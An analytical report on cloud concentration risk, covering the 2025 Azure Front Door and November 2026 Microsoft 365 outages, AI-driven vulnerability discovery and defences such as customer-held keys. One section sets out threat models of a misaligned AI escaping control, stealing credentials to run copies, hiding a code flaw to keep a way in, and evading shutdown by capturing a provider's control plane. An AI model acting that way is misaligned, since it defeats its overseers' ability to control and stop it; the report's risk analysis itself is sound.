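On 29 October a different series of changes again produced faulty settings. This time the settings passed every check, because the servers crashed only later, when they cleared the old settings from memory. By then the faulty settings had reached all locations, and the system had saved them as the "last known good" version it would return to after a failure. Each crashed server had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations, which took about four and a half hours. Businesses couldn't open the Azure Portal, and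 others had trouble with Outlook and Teams, according to The Tech Portal's *Microsoft Azure and 365 back after global outage, thousands report access issues* (2025).

Microsoft first explained the failure differently. It found that the trigger was an accidental change to a tenant's configuration (InfoQ, 2025), and The Stack quoted it as saying that a software defect had let the change "bypass safety validations". The later account by Tiwari and colleagues is more worrying, because engineers can close a bypass, but they have to redesign the checks if a harmful change passes all of them.

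Microsoft blocked all customers' changes until 5 November. It then made the servers process new settings completely before reporting success, and slowed the worldwide distribution of settings to about 45 minutes. It also planned to add a process called Food Taster to each server, which would load new settings before the processes that carry customers' traffic do.

### Microsoft 365, 12 and 13 November 2026

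Microsoft 365 users reach their mail through gateway servers, which accept connections from the internet and pass them on. Microsoft divides the gateways into thousands of units and separates them by region so that a failure in one region doesn't spread to another, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft 365障害、ゲートウェイの80%以上が応答不能に 世界規模に拡大した原因とは* (2026). Microsoft also has two gateway systems with different designs, so that many services can switch to one if the other fails.

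In July 2026 Microsoft began installing a fix on the gateways, in stages over several weeks. The fix contained a defect that nobody noticed for more than three months. It involved a lock, which lets only one task at a time change shared data. Under certain kinds of heavy load, tasks queued for the lock until the server stopped responding. The problem was worse on newer servers, whose many processor cores run more tasks at once. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage*, which follows an account by the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna, reports that load tests had focused on machines with fewer cores and used different traffic.

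At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, Microsoft's systems moved Teams traffic onto the gateways that also serve Exchange Online. A routing fault in the eastern United States caused the move, but it affected Teams traffic worldwide, according to Clubic's *Après la panne d’Outlook*. About 14 per cent of the gateways' capacity was also out of service. Lamanna attributed this to an unrelated issue on the previous day, while Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to planned maintenance. Even without the Teams traffic, the missing capacity meant that each remaining server had to carry about 16 per cent more than usual.

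The gateways kept working for 15 hours. At 16:20 UTC, when North American traffic peaked, servers began to stop responding. Microsoft's traffic system sent users to servers that still worked, and the extra load triggered the same defect there. The barriers between groups of servers should have stopped the cascade, but another fault disabled them, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*.

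During Microsoft's global outage, more than 80 per cent of the gateways stopped responding in less than two hours. ITPro gives that figure for the whole fleet, but El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* gives it for North America only. If users keep trying to connect, the remaining fifth faces five times its normal load. Information Age's *Microsoft issues 'Code Red' after huge global outage* quotes the final report's conclusion that "regional failure zones are too large".

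As at AWS, recovery was slow because the waiting requests overwhelmed each server again when it came back. Microsoft took three hours to realise that it was short of servers, not facing a surge of traffic. Its usual tools for undoing changes couldn't quickly reverse one made in July. Engineers had to take servers out of service in groups, restart them, install the repair, restart them again and return them to use.

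The outage ended at 16:10 UTC on 13 November, after 23 hours and 50 minutes. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* adds that its severity varied by region and that some users had partial access. Teams chats and meetings mostly kept working, because Microsoft could move Teams to other servers but couldn't do the same for Exchange Online.

During the Microsoft outage, British hospitals cancelled some operations and some staff went back to paper records, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). It cites an Anderson Economic Group estimate of about $7 billion in losses, or roughly $16 for each of Microsoft 365's 430 million users. Microsoft now plans to move Teams traffic only in the affected region when a fault occurs, and to give each service its own group of gateways in early 2027.

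### Fires, power cuts and drones

Physical damage usually stays where it happens. On 20 October 2026 a power fault in one London data centre disrupted 38 Google Cloud services, but the rest of Google's cloud kept running. The effects spread further through customers that depended on the disrupted services. CityNews reported that Revolut, a payments company, had trouble with card payments and transfers across Europe.

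The Iranian drone strikes on AWS sites in March 2026 damaged data centres deliberately. Concentration matters here because a few well-known buildings hold the machines of many organisations. Availability zones protect customers well if one building burns down by accident, because a second accident on the same day is very unlikely. They protect less well against an enemy who can aim at several buildings in the same week. Distance still helps, since a drone that hits a data centre in the Gulf doesn't damage one in Ireland. A drone strike doesn't give the attacker any data.

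### What an accident shows about an attack

The outages show that a setting, a software fix or an overload can cross barriers that engineers meant to be firm. How this evidence applies to an attack depends on what the attacker wants to do.

| Aim | Evidence from the outages | What an attacker would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a service | Faulty settings and overload stopped services worldwide | An employee's access, or a harmful sequence of requests that any customer can send |
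| Install a chosen change on many servers | The July fix reached gateways worldwide through the normal channel | Access to the code or the release system, and a way past its reviews and signature checks |
| Keep control | None, because engineers reversed the accidental changes | Credentials or hidden code that survive restarts and repairs |
| Read customers' data | None | Keys or tokens that the data services accept, or control of a server that handles decrypted data, and a way to copy data unnoticed |

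Accidental failures are the strongest evidence about attacks when the attacker's aim is to stop a service. In February 2017 an AWS employee trying to remove a few servers from a storage system mistyped one part of the command and removed many more, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*. An intruder with that employee's access could have typed the same command on purpose. w.media's *Microsoft Azure outage* describes a similar failure in Azure's West US region, caused by a software defect that added extra devices to a routine maintenance job.

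Customers' settings triggered the Front Door failure, so an attacker might not even need an employee's access. But the attacker would have to find the right sequence of changes without seeing Microsoft's code. Failed attempts would probably crash a few servers early in the roll-out, and Microsoft could trace the faulty settings to the attacker's account.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the November outage a "crazy perfect storm" because a hidden defect, missing capacity, a traffic shift and a peak hour had to coincide. An attacker who knew about the defect could have waited for the other conditions or added traffic to create them, so judging the risk by accidents alone underestimates what a well-informed attacker could do. But nobody at Microsoft knew about the defect, and an outsider would have had to find it first.

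Installing a chosen change on a server is much harder than crashing it, because far more faults can break a server than can give someone control of it. The July defect made servers wait for a lock but didn't let anyone run commands on them. To spy through the same channel, an attacker would have to get harmful code into an official update, as Russian spies did at SolarWinds.

If an attacker managed that, the staged roll-out would offer little protection. Each stage of a Front Door roll-out is checked for errors and delays, and well-written spyware needn't cause either. The July fix ran on gateways worldwide for more than three months before anyone found the defect. Providers therefore have to stop malicious code before the roll-out begins, through reviews, restricted access and checks on who built the software.

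Outages also reveal little about who can read data. During the AWS outage, many systems that couldn't check a user's identity refused access, which locked out customers but gave intruders nothing. An accidental key rotation in Azure's cloud for the US government had a similar effect. The management system couldn't fetch the rules it needed to check permissions, according to The Stack. A stolen signing key, by contrast, lets an intruder read mailboxes while every service keeps running normally.

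### When a dependency becomes a way in

A dependency that spreads an outage could also spread a break-in if one system relies on another's answers to decide who may do what. Redshift stopped working in every region because it got no answer from the identity service in Northern Virginia. If an intruder had controlled that service and sent false answers about which groups a user belonged to, Redshift might have granted access it should have refused, in every region. The outage shows how far false answers could have spread, but not whether an intruder could take control of the identity service.

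The November cascade gives less reason for concern of this kind. The gateways failed because they took on each other's traffic, and a server can take over another's users without having its passwords. Endicott reports in *Microsoft's Outlook outage didn't take long to become phishing bait* that Microsoft said the incident "did not impact customer data at rest". That statement is about an accident, so customers can't learn from it what an intruder in control of a gateway could have read.

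Front Door's servers receive customers' traffic directly, and the settings they load refer to customers' encryption certificates and signing secrets. A crash doesn't reveal any of these, but an intruder who captured one server might reach the secrets of a great many customers, depending on how the server protects them. Tiwari and colleagues planned to divide Front Door into small cells by June 2026, mainly to keep one customer's settings from harming others. The cells would also reduce what an intruder could take from one server, if each cell held only its own customers' secrets.

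An outage can also make ordinary attacks easier. During the November failure, Microsoft's mail-security tools took longer than usual to remove malicious messages that had already reached inboxes. Clubic also reports that some employees saw a button that let them skip the safety check on a link. *High volume phishing campaign uses Microsoft 365 outage lures* (Jasmin, Armer and Kale, 2026) describes how criminals used the outage as bait soon afterwards. Their messages claimed that held emails would be deleted within 24 hours unless the recipient acted. Microsoft found no evidence that this campaign had captured any passwords.

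Faster repairs can also spread failures faster. Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage* reports that Microsoft wants to install urgent security fixes worldwide within an hour of detecting a problem, after an earlier fix took five or six days. That would give attackers much less time to exploit a flaw. But if a fix had a defect that took several hours to appear, as the one at Front Door could have, it would reach every region before anybody noticed. An intruder who took control of the system that distributes the fixes could also reach every server within the hour.

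## Whether AI vulnerability discovery favours large providers or their attackers

Installing a fix everywhere within an hour helps only if the provider knows about the flaw. In 2026 AI systems became good enough at finding flaws that both providers and attackers could search far more code than before. In August AWS, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell the cloud services and AI models that a worried organisation would turn to.

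Ronen Gabay, chief executive of a company called UBTECH, told the Israeli news site ynet that no single organisation, however strong, can cope alone with foreign cyber armies. The hopeful argument for large clouds has four steps:

1. AI makes flaws cheap to find, for defenders and attackers alike.
2. Large providers can make better use of this than outsiders, because they have their own source code, plenty of computing power, early access to the strongest models and control of all their servers.
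3. Small organisations repair flaws late, which becomes more dangerous when attackers find flaws quickly.
4. Work that moves from many small owners to a few providers therefore becomes harder to penetrate.

### Cheap searches on both sides

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a model not released to the public, Claude Mythos Preview, to find flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

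The results for the large clouds are vaguer. Oracle was finding and fixing flaws in its products and cloud several times faster than before, and Microsoft expected its batches of patches to keep growing for some time. Anthropic's update does not include a count of flaws found inside AWS, Azure or Google Cloud.

Attackers can also search cheaply. The three-day search that found PwnEscape cost under $700 in model use, not counting the researchers' time. At that price, an intelligence agency with $1 million could pay for more than 1,400 searches, though many would find nothing.

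AI can make vulnerabilities easier to find without changing the chance of a break-in. In the model by Brolley and colleagues, a platform that spends *S* on security and holds a prize worth *P* has a 1 − S/P chance of a breach. If AI makes the hacker's effort *m* times as effective and the platform's spending *n* times as effective, the chance becomes 1 − (n/m)(S/P). When *S* is half of *P*, the chance is 50 per cent, and it doesn't change if both sides gain equally. If the hacker gains fourfold and the platform twofold, it rises to 75 per cent. If the platform gains fourfold and the hacker twofold, it falls to zero. The second step of the hopeful argument is in effect that *n* is larger than *m* for large providers.

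### Source code and quiet repairs

Access to source code gives less of an advantage than it used to for programs that companies distribute to their customers. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, but turning it into a working attack used to take rare skills. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and the model built complete attacks from 8 of them. It also built complete attacks from 8 of 18 patches for the Firefox browser. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a similar result from October 2026 with GLM-5.3, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

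Hosted services largely avoid this problem, because outsiders never receive the program or the patch and can only send requests and study the responses. This is probably the best reason to expect AI to widen the security gap between hosted and self-run software.

But providers also depend on open-source software, where anyone can see the fixes, as they could with PwnEscape. According to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*, the security company Depthfirst counted 5,976 Linux kernel flaws published during part of 2026 and warned that the major distributions, which package Linux for others, were far behind in passing on the fixes. A provider with its own kernel engineers, such as OVHcloud, doesn't have to wait for a distribution, but few small firms could repair a kernel themselves.

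### A lead of about half a year

AI companies have begun to give defenders their strongest models first. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The advantage lasts until attackers can get an equally good model. Open-weight models are a good measure of when that happens, because anyone can download them and run them without the developer's safeguards.

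On 16 October Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, a US government testing centre, judged that one of the two, GLM-5.2, was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

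The lag also depends on the task. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that, by Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known flaws, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8. On a test of building attacks from flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0. Attackers usually need several steps to break out of one customer's account and into others, as in ChaosDB, so GLM-5.3's weakness at building attacks should protect providers for longer than the first test suggests.

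*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai gave vetted security partners only two weeks with the model before anyone could download it. Uren (2026) had already argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models were undermining attempts to keep cybersecurity abilities in safe hands. Calling the debate moot goes too far, because a half-year lead over free models is valuable to a defender who can find and repair most serious flaws in that time. But that defender may not have a lead over intelligence agencies, whose own models outsiders can't test.

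### Repairs are slower than discoveries

The open-source part of Project Glasswing shows how little defenders may repair in half a year. By late May Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model had rated 6,202 suspected flaws as serious. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 91 per cent as real and 62 per cent as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

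Garrity (2026) revisited the numbers after nearly five months in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. By then Anthropic listed 26,153 findings of all severities. Its public ledger contained 2,736 of these, with 202 of them marked as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421 fixes, or 1.6 per cent of all findings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about flaws, but he took the numbers from Anthropic's own pages. Schneier had complained earlier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic expected the public to take its word for the rest.

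Many of the unrepaired flaws are probably minor. Among the flaws in the ledger that both the model and the maintainers rated, the model called 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. Even so, at this pace of repair, defenders would gain little from a six-month lead.

Providers should do much better at repairing their own code because they don't have to persuade volunteers. Businesses used another Anthropic tool to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes the speed largely to their working on their own programs. Faults in a system's design take longer to fix than faults in a few lines of code. Microsoft, for example, needed eight months to remove the Cosmos DB master key.

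### What customers leave unrepaired

The third step of the hopeful argument is that small organisations patch late. Datadog (2026), which sells monitoring and security software, reported in February that 87 per cent of organisations were running software with at least one known, exploitable flaw. The typical outside component was 278 days out of date, up from 215 days a year earlier. A survey by Palo Alto Networks, reported in Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026), found that organisations took an average of 18.4 days to install a fix after identifying a security problem in their code. Neither source separates small organisations from large ones, so this evidence shows only that organisations in general patch late.

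AI has since made the backlog longer. According to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), the median cloud workload (a program that a customer runs on AWS, Azure or Google Cloud) had 4 high or critical flaws in February 2026 and 16 in November. Datadog attributes the increase to AI models that find flaws, above all Mythos. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) dates the figure of 4 to May instead, and adds that the median was already 14 in June. Both dates can be right if the median stayed at 4 until May.

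Datadog counts published flaws in outside components that customers' programs use. Most of these flaws existed before anyone published them, so the programs did not become four times worse, but attackers can now look the flaws up. Datadog's February report found that only 18 per cent of flaws labelled critical were still critical once it considered how the program was running, so a count of 16 exaggerates the danger. As evidence that the danger is real, Datadog cites Google's finding that 44.5 per cent of intrusions began with a software flaw. Datadog dates this finding to the first half of 2026, but it covers the second half of 2025, before Mythos, so it can't show the effect of the new models.

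None of the 16 flaws is in the provider's own code, so a firm that moves its programs to rented virtual machines gains little from the provider's AI. The hopeful argument is therefore much stronger for a firm that switches from its own mail server to hosted mail than for one that moves the same server to a rented machine.

When attacks take less effort, small firms also lose some of the protection they had from being ignored. In the calculation by Geer, Jardine and Leverett, a firm that faces one attack is safer with a large cloud provider only if the provider faces no more than 287 attacks. If AI raises the number of attacks on the firm to ten, the limit rises to about 2,875. This assumes that AI does not lower the firm's or the provider's chance of stopping each attack.

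### The case for the attackers

The opposing argument is that a provider has to find nearly every serious flaw, while an attacker may need only one. Providers have vast amounts of code, and some of it is old, like the 2016 software behind Azurescape. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs expects more flaws that are 10 or 15 years old to surface over the next 12 to 18 months, as AI examines code that nobody has reviewed since it was written. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* quotes him as saying that the tools for such searches have become ten times cheaper.

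Each new model can also find flaws that earlier models missed. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Anthropic model two versions earlier. If the two searches were equally thorough, most of the 271 were probably already there during the first one. A provider that has fixed everything one model can find may therefore still have hundreds of flaws that the next model will find. The provider would be able to look for them first, and people with open-weight models could do so about half a year later.

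Large providers are valuable targets, so they also attract the most capable attackers, who will look beyond ordinary bugs. Some may attack the mathematics behind signing keys. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, testing unreleased models, have found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, although Anthropic (2026) says these are not an immediate threat to the public. Other attackers will combine small weaknesses. Datadog describes AI agents that combined exposed settings, excessive permissions and old credentials in intrusions lasting several days.

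### Twenty flaws

Suppose a provider's systems contain 20 undiscovered flaws, each of which would let an intruder reach every customer. The provider has a 90 per cent chance of finding each flaw first, and it immediately repairs those it finds. Attackers find half of the flaws that the provider misses. Each flaw then has a 5 per cent chance (0.1 × 0.5) of leading to a break-in, and the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the provider has a 99 per cent chance of finding each flaw first, the chance of at least one break-in falls to 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10 per cent.

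If its code has 20 flaws, a provider that finds 90 per cent of them is still more likely than not to lose everything. To bring the chance down to 1 per cent, it has to find about 99.9 per cent. More code makes the task harder because it contains more flaws. With 200 flaws, a provider that finds 99 per cent of them still has a 63 per cent chance of a break-in.

The number 20 is invented, but a handful of such flaws in a large provider's systems at any time is believable. In 2025 researchers reported two of roughly this reach at Microsoft alone, CosmosEscape and the actor-token flaw in Entra ID. Outside researchers found both, which makes little difference to the example as long as they report what they find and attackers don't find it first.

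The example also assumes that the provider repairs flaws immediately. If attackers independently find 1 per cent of the flaws the provider knows about before it repairs them, the chance of a break-in rises from 64 to 70 per cent for the provider that finds 90 per cent of flaws, and from 10 to 26 per cent for the one that finds 99 per cent. Slow repairs therefore add more risk for the provider that finds more flaws.

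### When both sides find the same flaws

Whether attackers find half of the flaws the provider misses depends on how similar their searches are. If both sides use similar models, flaws that are hard for the provider to find will be hard for attackers too. If attackers use different methods, or concentrate on parts of the system the provider has neglected, they may find most of the remaining flaws.

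| Share of missed flaws that attackers find | Provider finds 90% first | Provider finds 99% first |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 18% | 2% |
| Half | 64% | 10% |
| Nine in ten | 85% | 17% |

Some evidence suggests that AI searches often find the same flaws. STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* describes an attack on Linux prepared for a hacking contest, using a flaw found with AI. The flaw had been in the code for two or three years, but somebody else reported it two days before the contest. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that had been fixed before Anthropic reported them. Adel Ka needed only a one-word hint to find PwnEscape independently. This overlap favours providers only if they search before attackers do. These cases are also a biased sample, because people can notice when two searches find the same flaw but not when a silent attacker alone has found one.

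A provider could estimate how many flaws it has yet to find with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose its main search finds 2,000 flaws, and a separate search with a different model finds 1,000, of which 900 are already on the first list. The first search then probably found about 90 per cent of all the flaws, so the total is about 2,220. The two searches together found 2,100, which leaves about 120 undiscovered. If both models tend to miss the same flaws, the lists will overlap too much and the true remainder will be larger. Providers have the source code and computing power to do this regularly, and the result would be a much better measure of their safety than the number of flaws they have repaired.

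The chance of a break-in also depends on whether the flaws tend to be missed and found together. Suppose the provider's model finds all 20 flaws nine times in ten, and otherwise misses all of them because it doesn't recognise their kind. Suppose also that attackers who then look are equally likely to find all of them or none. Attackers still find one flaw on average, but the chance of a break-in is only 5 per cent, compared with 64 per cent when the flaws are independent. However, the intruder would then have 20 ways in, and closing the first one wouldn't be enough. Using several different models makes it less likely that all the flaws are missed together.

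### An AI that seeks computing power

An attacker could also be an AI system. AI safety researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In many of their threat models, such a system seeks computing power because it helps with almost any aim. In a scenario called rogue replication, a copy of a model escapes its developer's control, earns or steals money, and uses it to run more copies. In another, the model never leaves its developer's servers but uses them without permission. In July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

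Large clouds would be a natural target for a system like this because they have many of the machines it would need. They also host many of the strongest models. Datadog found that more than one in five organisations use AI models through services such as Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure Foundry and Google's equivalent. A model running inside a provider's own service is already past several barriers that a human intruder would have to cross.

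The model might not need to break in, since clouds rent machines to almost anyone who can pay. It could also use stolen credentials, as people already do. Voice&Data reports that Datadog identified tools that test whether stolen AWS credentials give access to Bedrock, and saw such tests at 12 organisations within 30 days. Azure creates long-lived keys for its AI service by default, and 97 per cent of organisations leave this setting unchanged.

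AI systems also write and install much of the software that runs in these clouds. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, nearly three quarters of organisations let AI agents change code, the systems that build and release it, or live services. Forty per cent had at some point been unable to reconstruct what an agent had done, and 53 per cent of engineers recorded agents' actions under their own names. The survey covers cloud customers, so providers may be stricter with their own code.

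The example of 20 flaws assumes that the provider's search misses flaws by accident, which may not be true if a misaligned model writes or checks the code. The model could leave one flaw in the code, or fail to report one it had found, to give itself a way in. The provider would then be exposed even if the model reported the other 19. A second model would help only if it didn't have the same aims, which is a reason to use one from a different developer.

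### Watching and shutting off

A few large providers would be easier to watch than millions of separate servers. A provider knows who pays for each machine, sees unusual network traffic and can stop a virtual machine with one command. Even so, Amazon took about a month to disrupt the AI agents that attacked its decoys. Separate owners respond much more slowly, though, as the React2Shell attacks showed.

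How much this helps depends on how quickly owners of servers outside the large clouds respond. Suppose that 1,000 copies of a rogue model are running, 900 in large clouds and 100 on other servers, and that each group would double every week if nobody interfered. Each week, the large providers delete 90 per cent of the copies they host, and the other owners delete 10 per cent of theirs. After four weeks, one or two copies remain in the large clouds but about 1,050 are running elsewhere, so the total is slightly higher than at the start.

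The shortage of suitable machines outside the large clouds would slow this growth. Z.ai's smaller open-weight model, GLM-5.3 Flash, has 320 billion parameters, which fill about 320 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. An ordinary office server can't run it at a useful speed, but a well-equipped company or a small cloud can. Closed models that exist only in a few data centres are easier to contain, as long as nobody copies them out.

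Cloud providers can't always see what their customers are running, because they have deliberately designed their systems to make that difficult. The barrier in AWS's Nitro system that protects a hospital's records from a dishonest engineer would also hide a rogue model, so AWS would have to judge the model by its payments, network traffic and chip use.

Shutting off a suspicious account is easy, but shutting off a region would harm everyone who depends on it, as Microsoft's accidental outage in November harmed British hospitals. Stopping a model that ran in many customers' accounts with stolen credentials would be harder than shutting off one account but less disruptive than shutting off a region. Organisations in the Palo Alto Networks survey took an average of 2.5 days to cancel or replace stolen credentials, partly because other programs depended on them.

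The off switch is part of the provider's control plane. It works well against a model that is only a tenant, but a model that had captured the control plane could ignore the command to stop, start new copies faster than staff could delete them, or delete the staff's accounts first. Millions of separate servers have no common switch for an attacker to capture, but this also means nobody could stop everything on them at once.

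## Ways to reduce the danger: diversity, customer-held keys and public oversight

Organisations can spread their computing across several owners or limit what any one provider can read, and governments can inspect the providers. Some of these measures make outages less likely but increase the risk of theft.

### What a second provider is for

A firm may rent from two clouds to survive an outage or to lose less in a break-in, and which of these it achieves depends on where it puts its data. In the example of 10,000 organisations, a customer had a 2 per cent yearly chance of a breach through its own mistakes and a 1 per cent chance that an intruder would capture the provider, about 3 per cent in total. Suppose a second provider adds the same risks independently, and each provider is out of service 0.23 per cent of the time, the figure in the model by Asensio and colleagues.

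| Arrangement | Yearly chance that a thief gets something | Yearly chance that a thief gets everything | Time out of service per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 3.0% | 3.0% | 20 hours |
| One provider, with an encrypted spare copy at another and the key stored elsewhere | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3 minutes, plus the time to switch |
| Two full live copies | 5.9% | 5.9% | 3 minutes |
| Half of the data at each provider | 5.9% | 0.1% | 20 hours for each half |

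Keeping two live copies almost doubles the risk of theft, raising it above the 5 per cent the firm faced with its own server. Splitting the data doesn't change the average amount stolen, but it makes a total loss very unlikely. The encrypted spare copy gives most of the protection against outages if the firm practises switching to it, and adds no risk of theft as long as the key stays safe.

Live copies also increase the number of organisations exposed when an attacker captures one provider. If three providers each serve a third of the 10,000 organisations, capturing one exposes about 3,300. If every organisation keeps a full live copy at two of the three, capturing one exposes about 6,700.

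A stock exchange or hospital may reasonably accept this, because an outage harms it immediately. A law firm with confidential files has less reason to. A small business probably shouldn't try, since the same few staff would have to learn two sets of security settings. All these figures also assume that providers fail independently, but providers that run the same Linux code share its flaws.

### How often customers leave

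The spare copy is useful only if the firm's programs will run at the other provider. In July 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded an investigation of cloud services, which found that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched provider each year. Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 per cent of UK spending on rented infrastructure.

The CMA blamed technical and commercial barriers. A program written for one provider's database or identity service needs rewriting for another's, and providers charge customers for moving data out. The CMA also found that Microsoft's licensing terms put rival clouds at a disadvantage when customers wanted to run Microsoft software on them. Its inquiry recommended that the CMA consider using its newer powers over digital markets against Amazon and Microsoft.

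A low switching rate weakens the penalty for neglecting security. If 1 per cent of customers switched each year, about 90 per cent would still be with the same provider after ten years. In the model by Brolley and colleagues, a breached platform loses only its fee, and if its customers can't leave, it may not lose even that. But a low switching rate doesn't prove that customers are trapped, because satisfied customers also stay.

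Easier switching would therefore help mainly by giving providers more reason to invest in security. It would do little for a customer in the middle of an attack, because someone moving in a hurry can easily leave a database open to the internet or forget to remove an old access role.

### National clouds and a return to on-premises

A "sovereign" cloud is under the control of one country or region. It may belong to a local company or be a separate copy of a large provider's system with local staff. Governments want such clouds mainly to prevent foreign governments from demanding their data or cutting off their service.

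Separate copies of a large provider's system can also contain a break-in, as Microsoft's national clouds probably would have done with the flaw Mollema found in Entra ID. Each copy benefits from the provider's engineering but has its own keys. The copies still have the same flaws in their code, and a harmful update could reach all of them.

A local company's system is more independent, but the company may have fewer specialists. It also still relies on shared software, as OVHcloud found with Januscape. A national cloud that holds most of a government's records is an obvious target for foreign spies. If it replaces 50 ministries' separate servers, it increases concentration within that country while reducing it worldwide.

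Moving back on-premises removes the risk that someone captures the provider. In the 10,000-organisation example, it makes sense only for an organisation that can keep its own yearly risk below 3 per cent. Some can, such as a bank with a large security team or a power station whose control system doesn't need an internet connection. For most small firms, the attacks on Exchange and SharePoint servers are a strong argument against moving back.

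### Keys that the provider doesn't hold

Customers who don't want to rely on the provider's own encryption keys have three main alternatives:

- Customer-managed keys stay in the provider's key service, but the customer decides when to replace or cancel them.
- External keys stay on equipment outside the provider's control. The cloud service asks for the key when it needs to decrypt something.
- With client-side encryption, the customer scrambles the data before uploading it, and the provider never sees the readable version.

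Under the first two arrangements, the cloud service still decrypts data for anyone it accepts as an authorised user. Their main benefit is that a customer who learns of a break-in can cancel the key, which locks out both the intruder and the customer's own staff.

Client-side encryption gives much stronger protection but is less convenient, because the provider can't search the messages, filter them properly for fraud or recover them if the customer loses the key. British rules require critical cloud providers to return a customer's data when a service ends, but not to decrypt it if only the customer has the key (Bank of England, 2024).

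The customer also has to protect the key server. If that server accepts the cloud provider's tokens as proof of identity, someone who can forge those tokens may be able to fetch the keys as well, so the server needs a separate login.

Two organisations can also hold a key jointly, so that neither can use it alone. For example, the digit 7 can be split by giving one organisation a random digit, say 4, and the other the remaining 3. Neither digit alone reveals anything about the 7. If each holder has an independent 3 per cent chance of a breach in a year, a thief gets both parts about once in 1,100 years. But the service now stops whenever either holder is unavailable, which at the rate in the table above is about 40 hours a year. Keeping two live copies of the key has the opposite effect, reducing outages but increasing the risk of theft.

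### Hardware that hides data from the server's operator

Confidential computing protects data while a program is using it, which ordinary encryption does not. The processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so the hypervisor and the provider's staff see only scrambled data. The processor can also issue a signed statement of what software the machine is running, which the customer can check before sending any secrets.

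Memory encryption is a good defence against the virtual machine escapes of 2026. An attacker who took control of a host with Januscape could still shut down the other virtual machines on it but shouldn't be able to read their memory. Encryption doesn't protect against flaws in the program running inside a virtual machine, because that program needs access to the unencrypted data.

Confidential computing also moves trust from the cloud provider to the chip maker. Only a few companies make server processors, and customers of many clouds would depend on the same one. A flaw in that company's chip design, or the theft of a key used to certify its chips, could affect all those customers at once.

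Hospitals, banks and others with very sensitive data gain most from this protection. Small firms gain little unless a provider builds it into services they already use. Providers can also use it for their own secrets, as Microsoft has begun to do for the machines that sign Entra ID tokens.

### A separate login for emergencies

Some organisations keep a few administrator accounts, a contact list and a messaging tool on a system that doesn't depend on their main identity service. Staff can then coordinate repairs if the service fails, and can communicate without an intruder reading their messages if it has been taken over. Emergency accounts inside the same Microsoft tenant don't achieve this, because someone with full control of the tenant could delete them.

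This is one of the cheapest remedies and is useful to organisations of almost any size. It limits how long a disaster lasts but doesn't reduce the number of customers affected. The accounts are also a danger because they are powerful and seldom used, so owners should keep the credentials offline and set an alarm for every login.

### Which remedies would have kept Storm-0558 out

The only remedies that would have stopped Storm-0558's forged tokens are those that keep readable mail out of Exchange Online or make the service require proof that can't be forged with Microsoft's key.

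| Remedy | Would it have protected the mail? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-managed or external keys | No | Exchange Online would have asked for the key and decrypted the messages |
| Client-side encryption, with a separate login for the keys | Mostly | The spies would have got scrambled text, but could still have seen who wrote to whom and when |
| Confidential computing for the mail service | No | The mail program itself accepted the forged tokens |
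| Separate emergency login | No | The forged tokens never passed through the customer's login |
| Second live copy elsewhere | No | The copy in Exchange Online would have remained open |
| Mail on the customer's own server | Yes | The server would not have accepted Microsoft's consumer key, but attackers could have used its own flaws |

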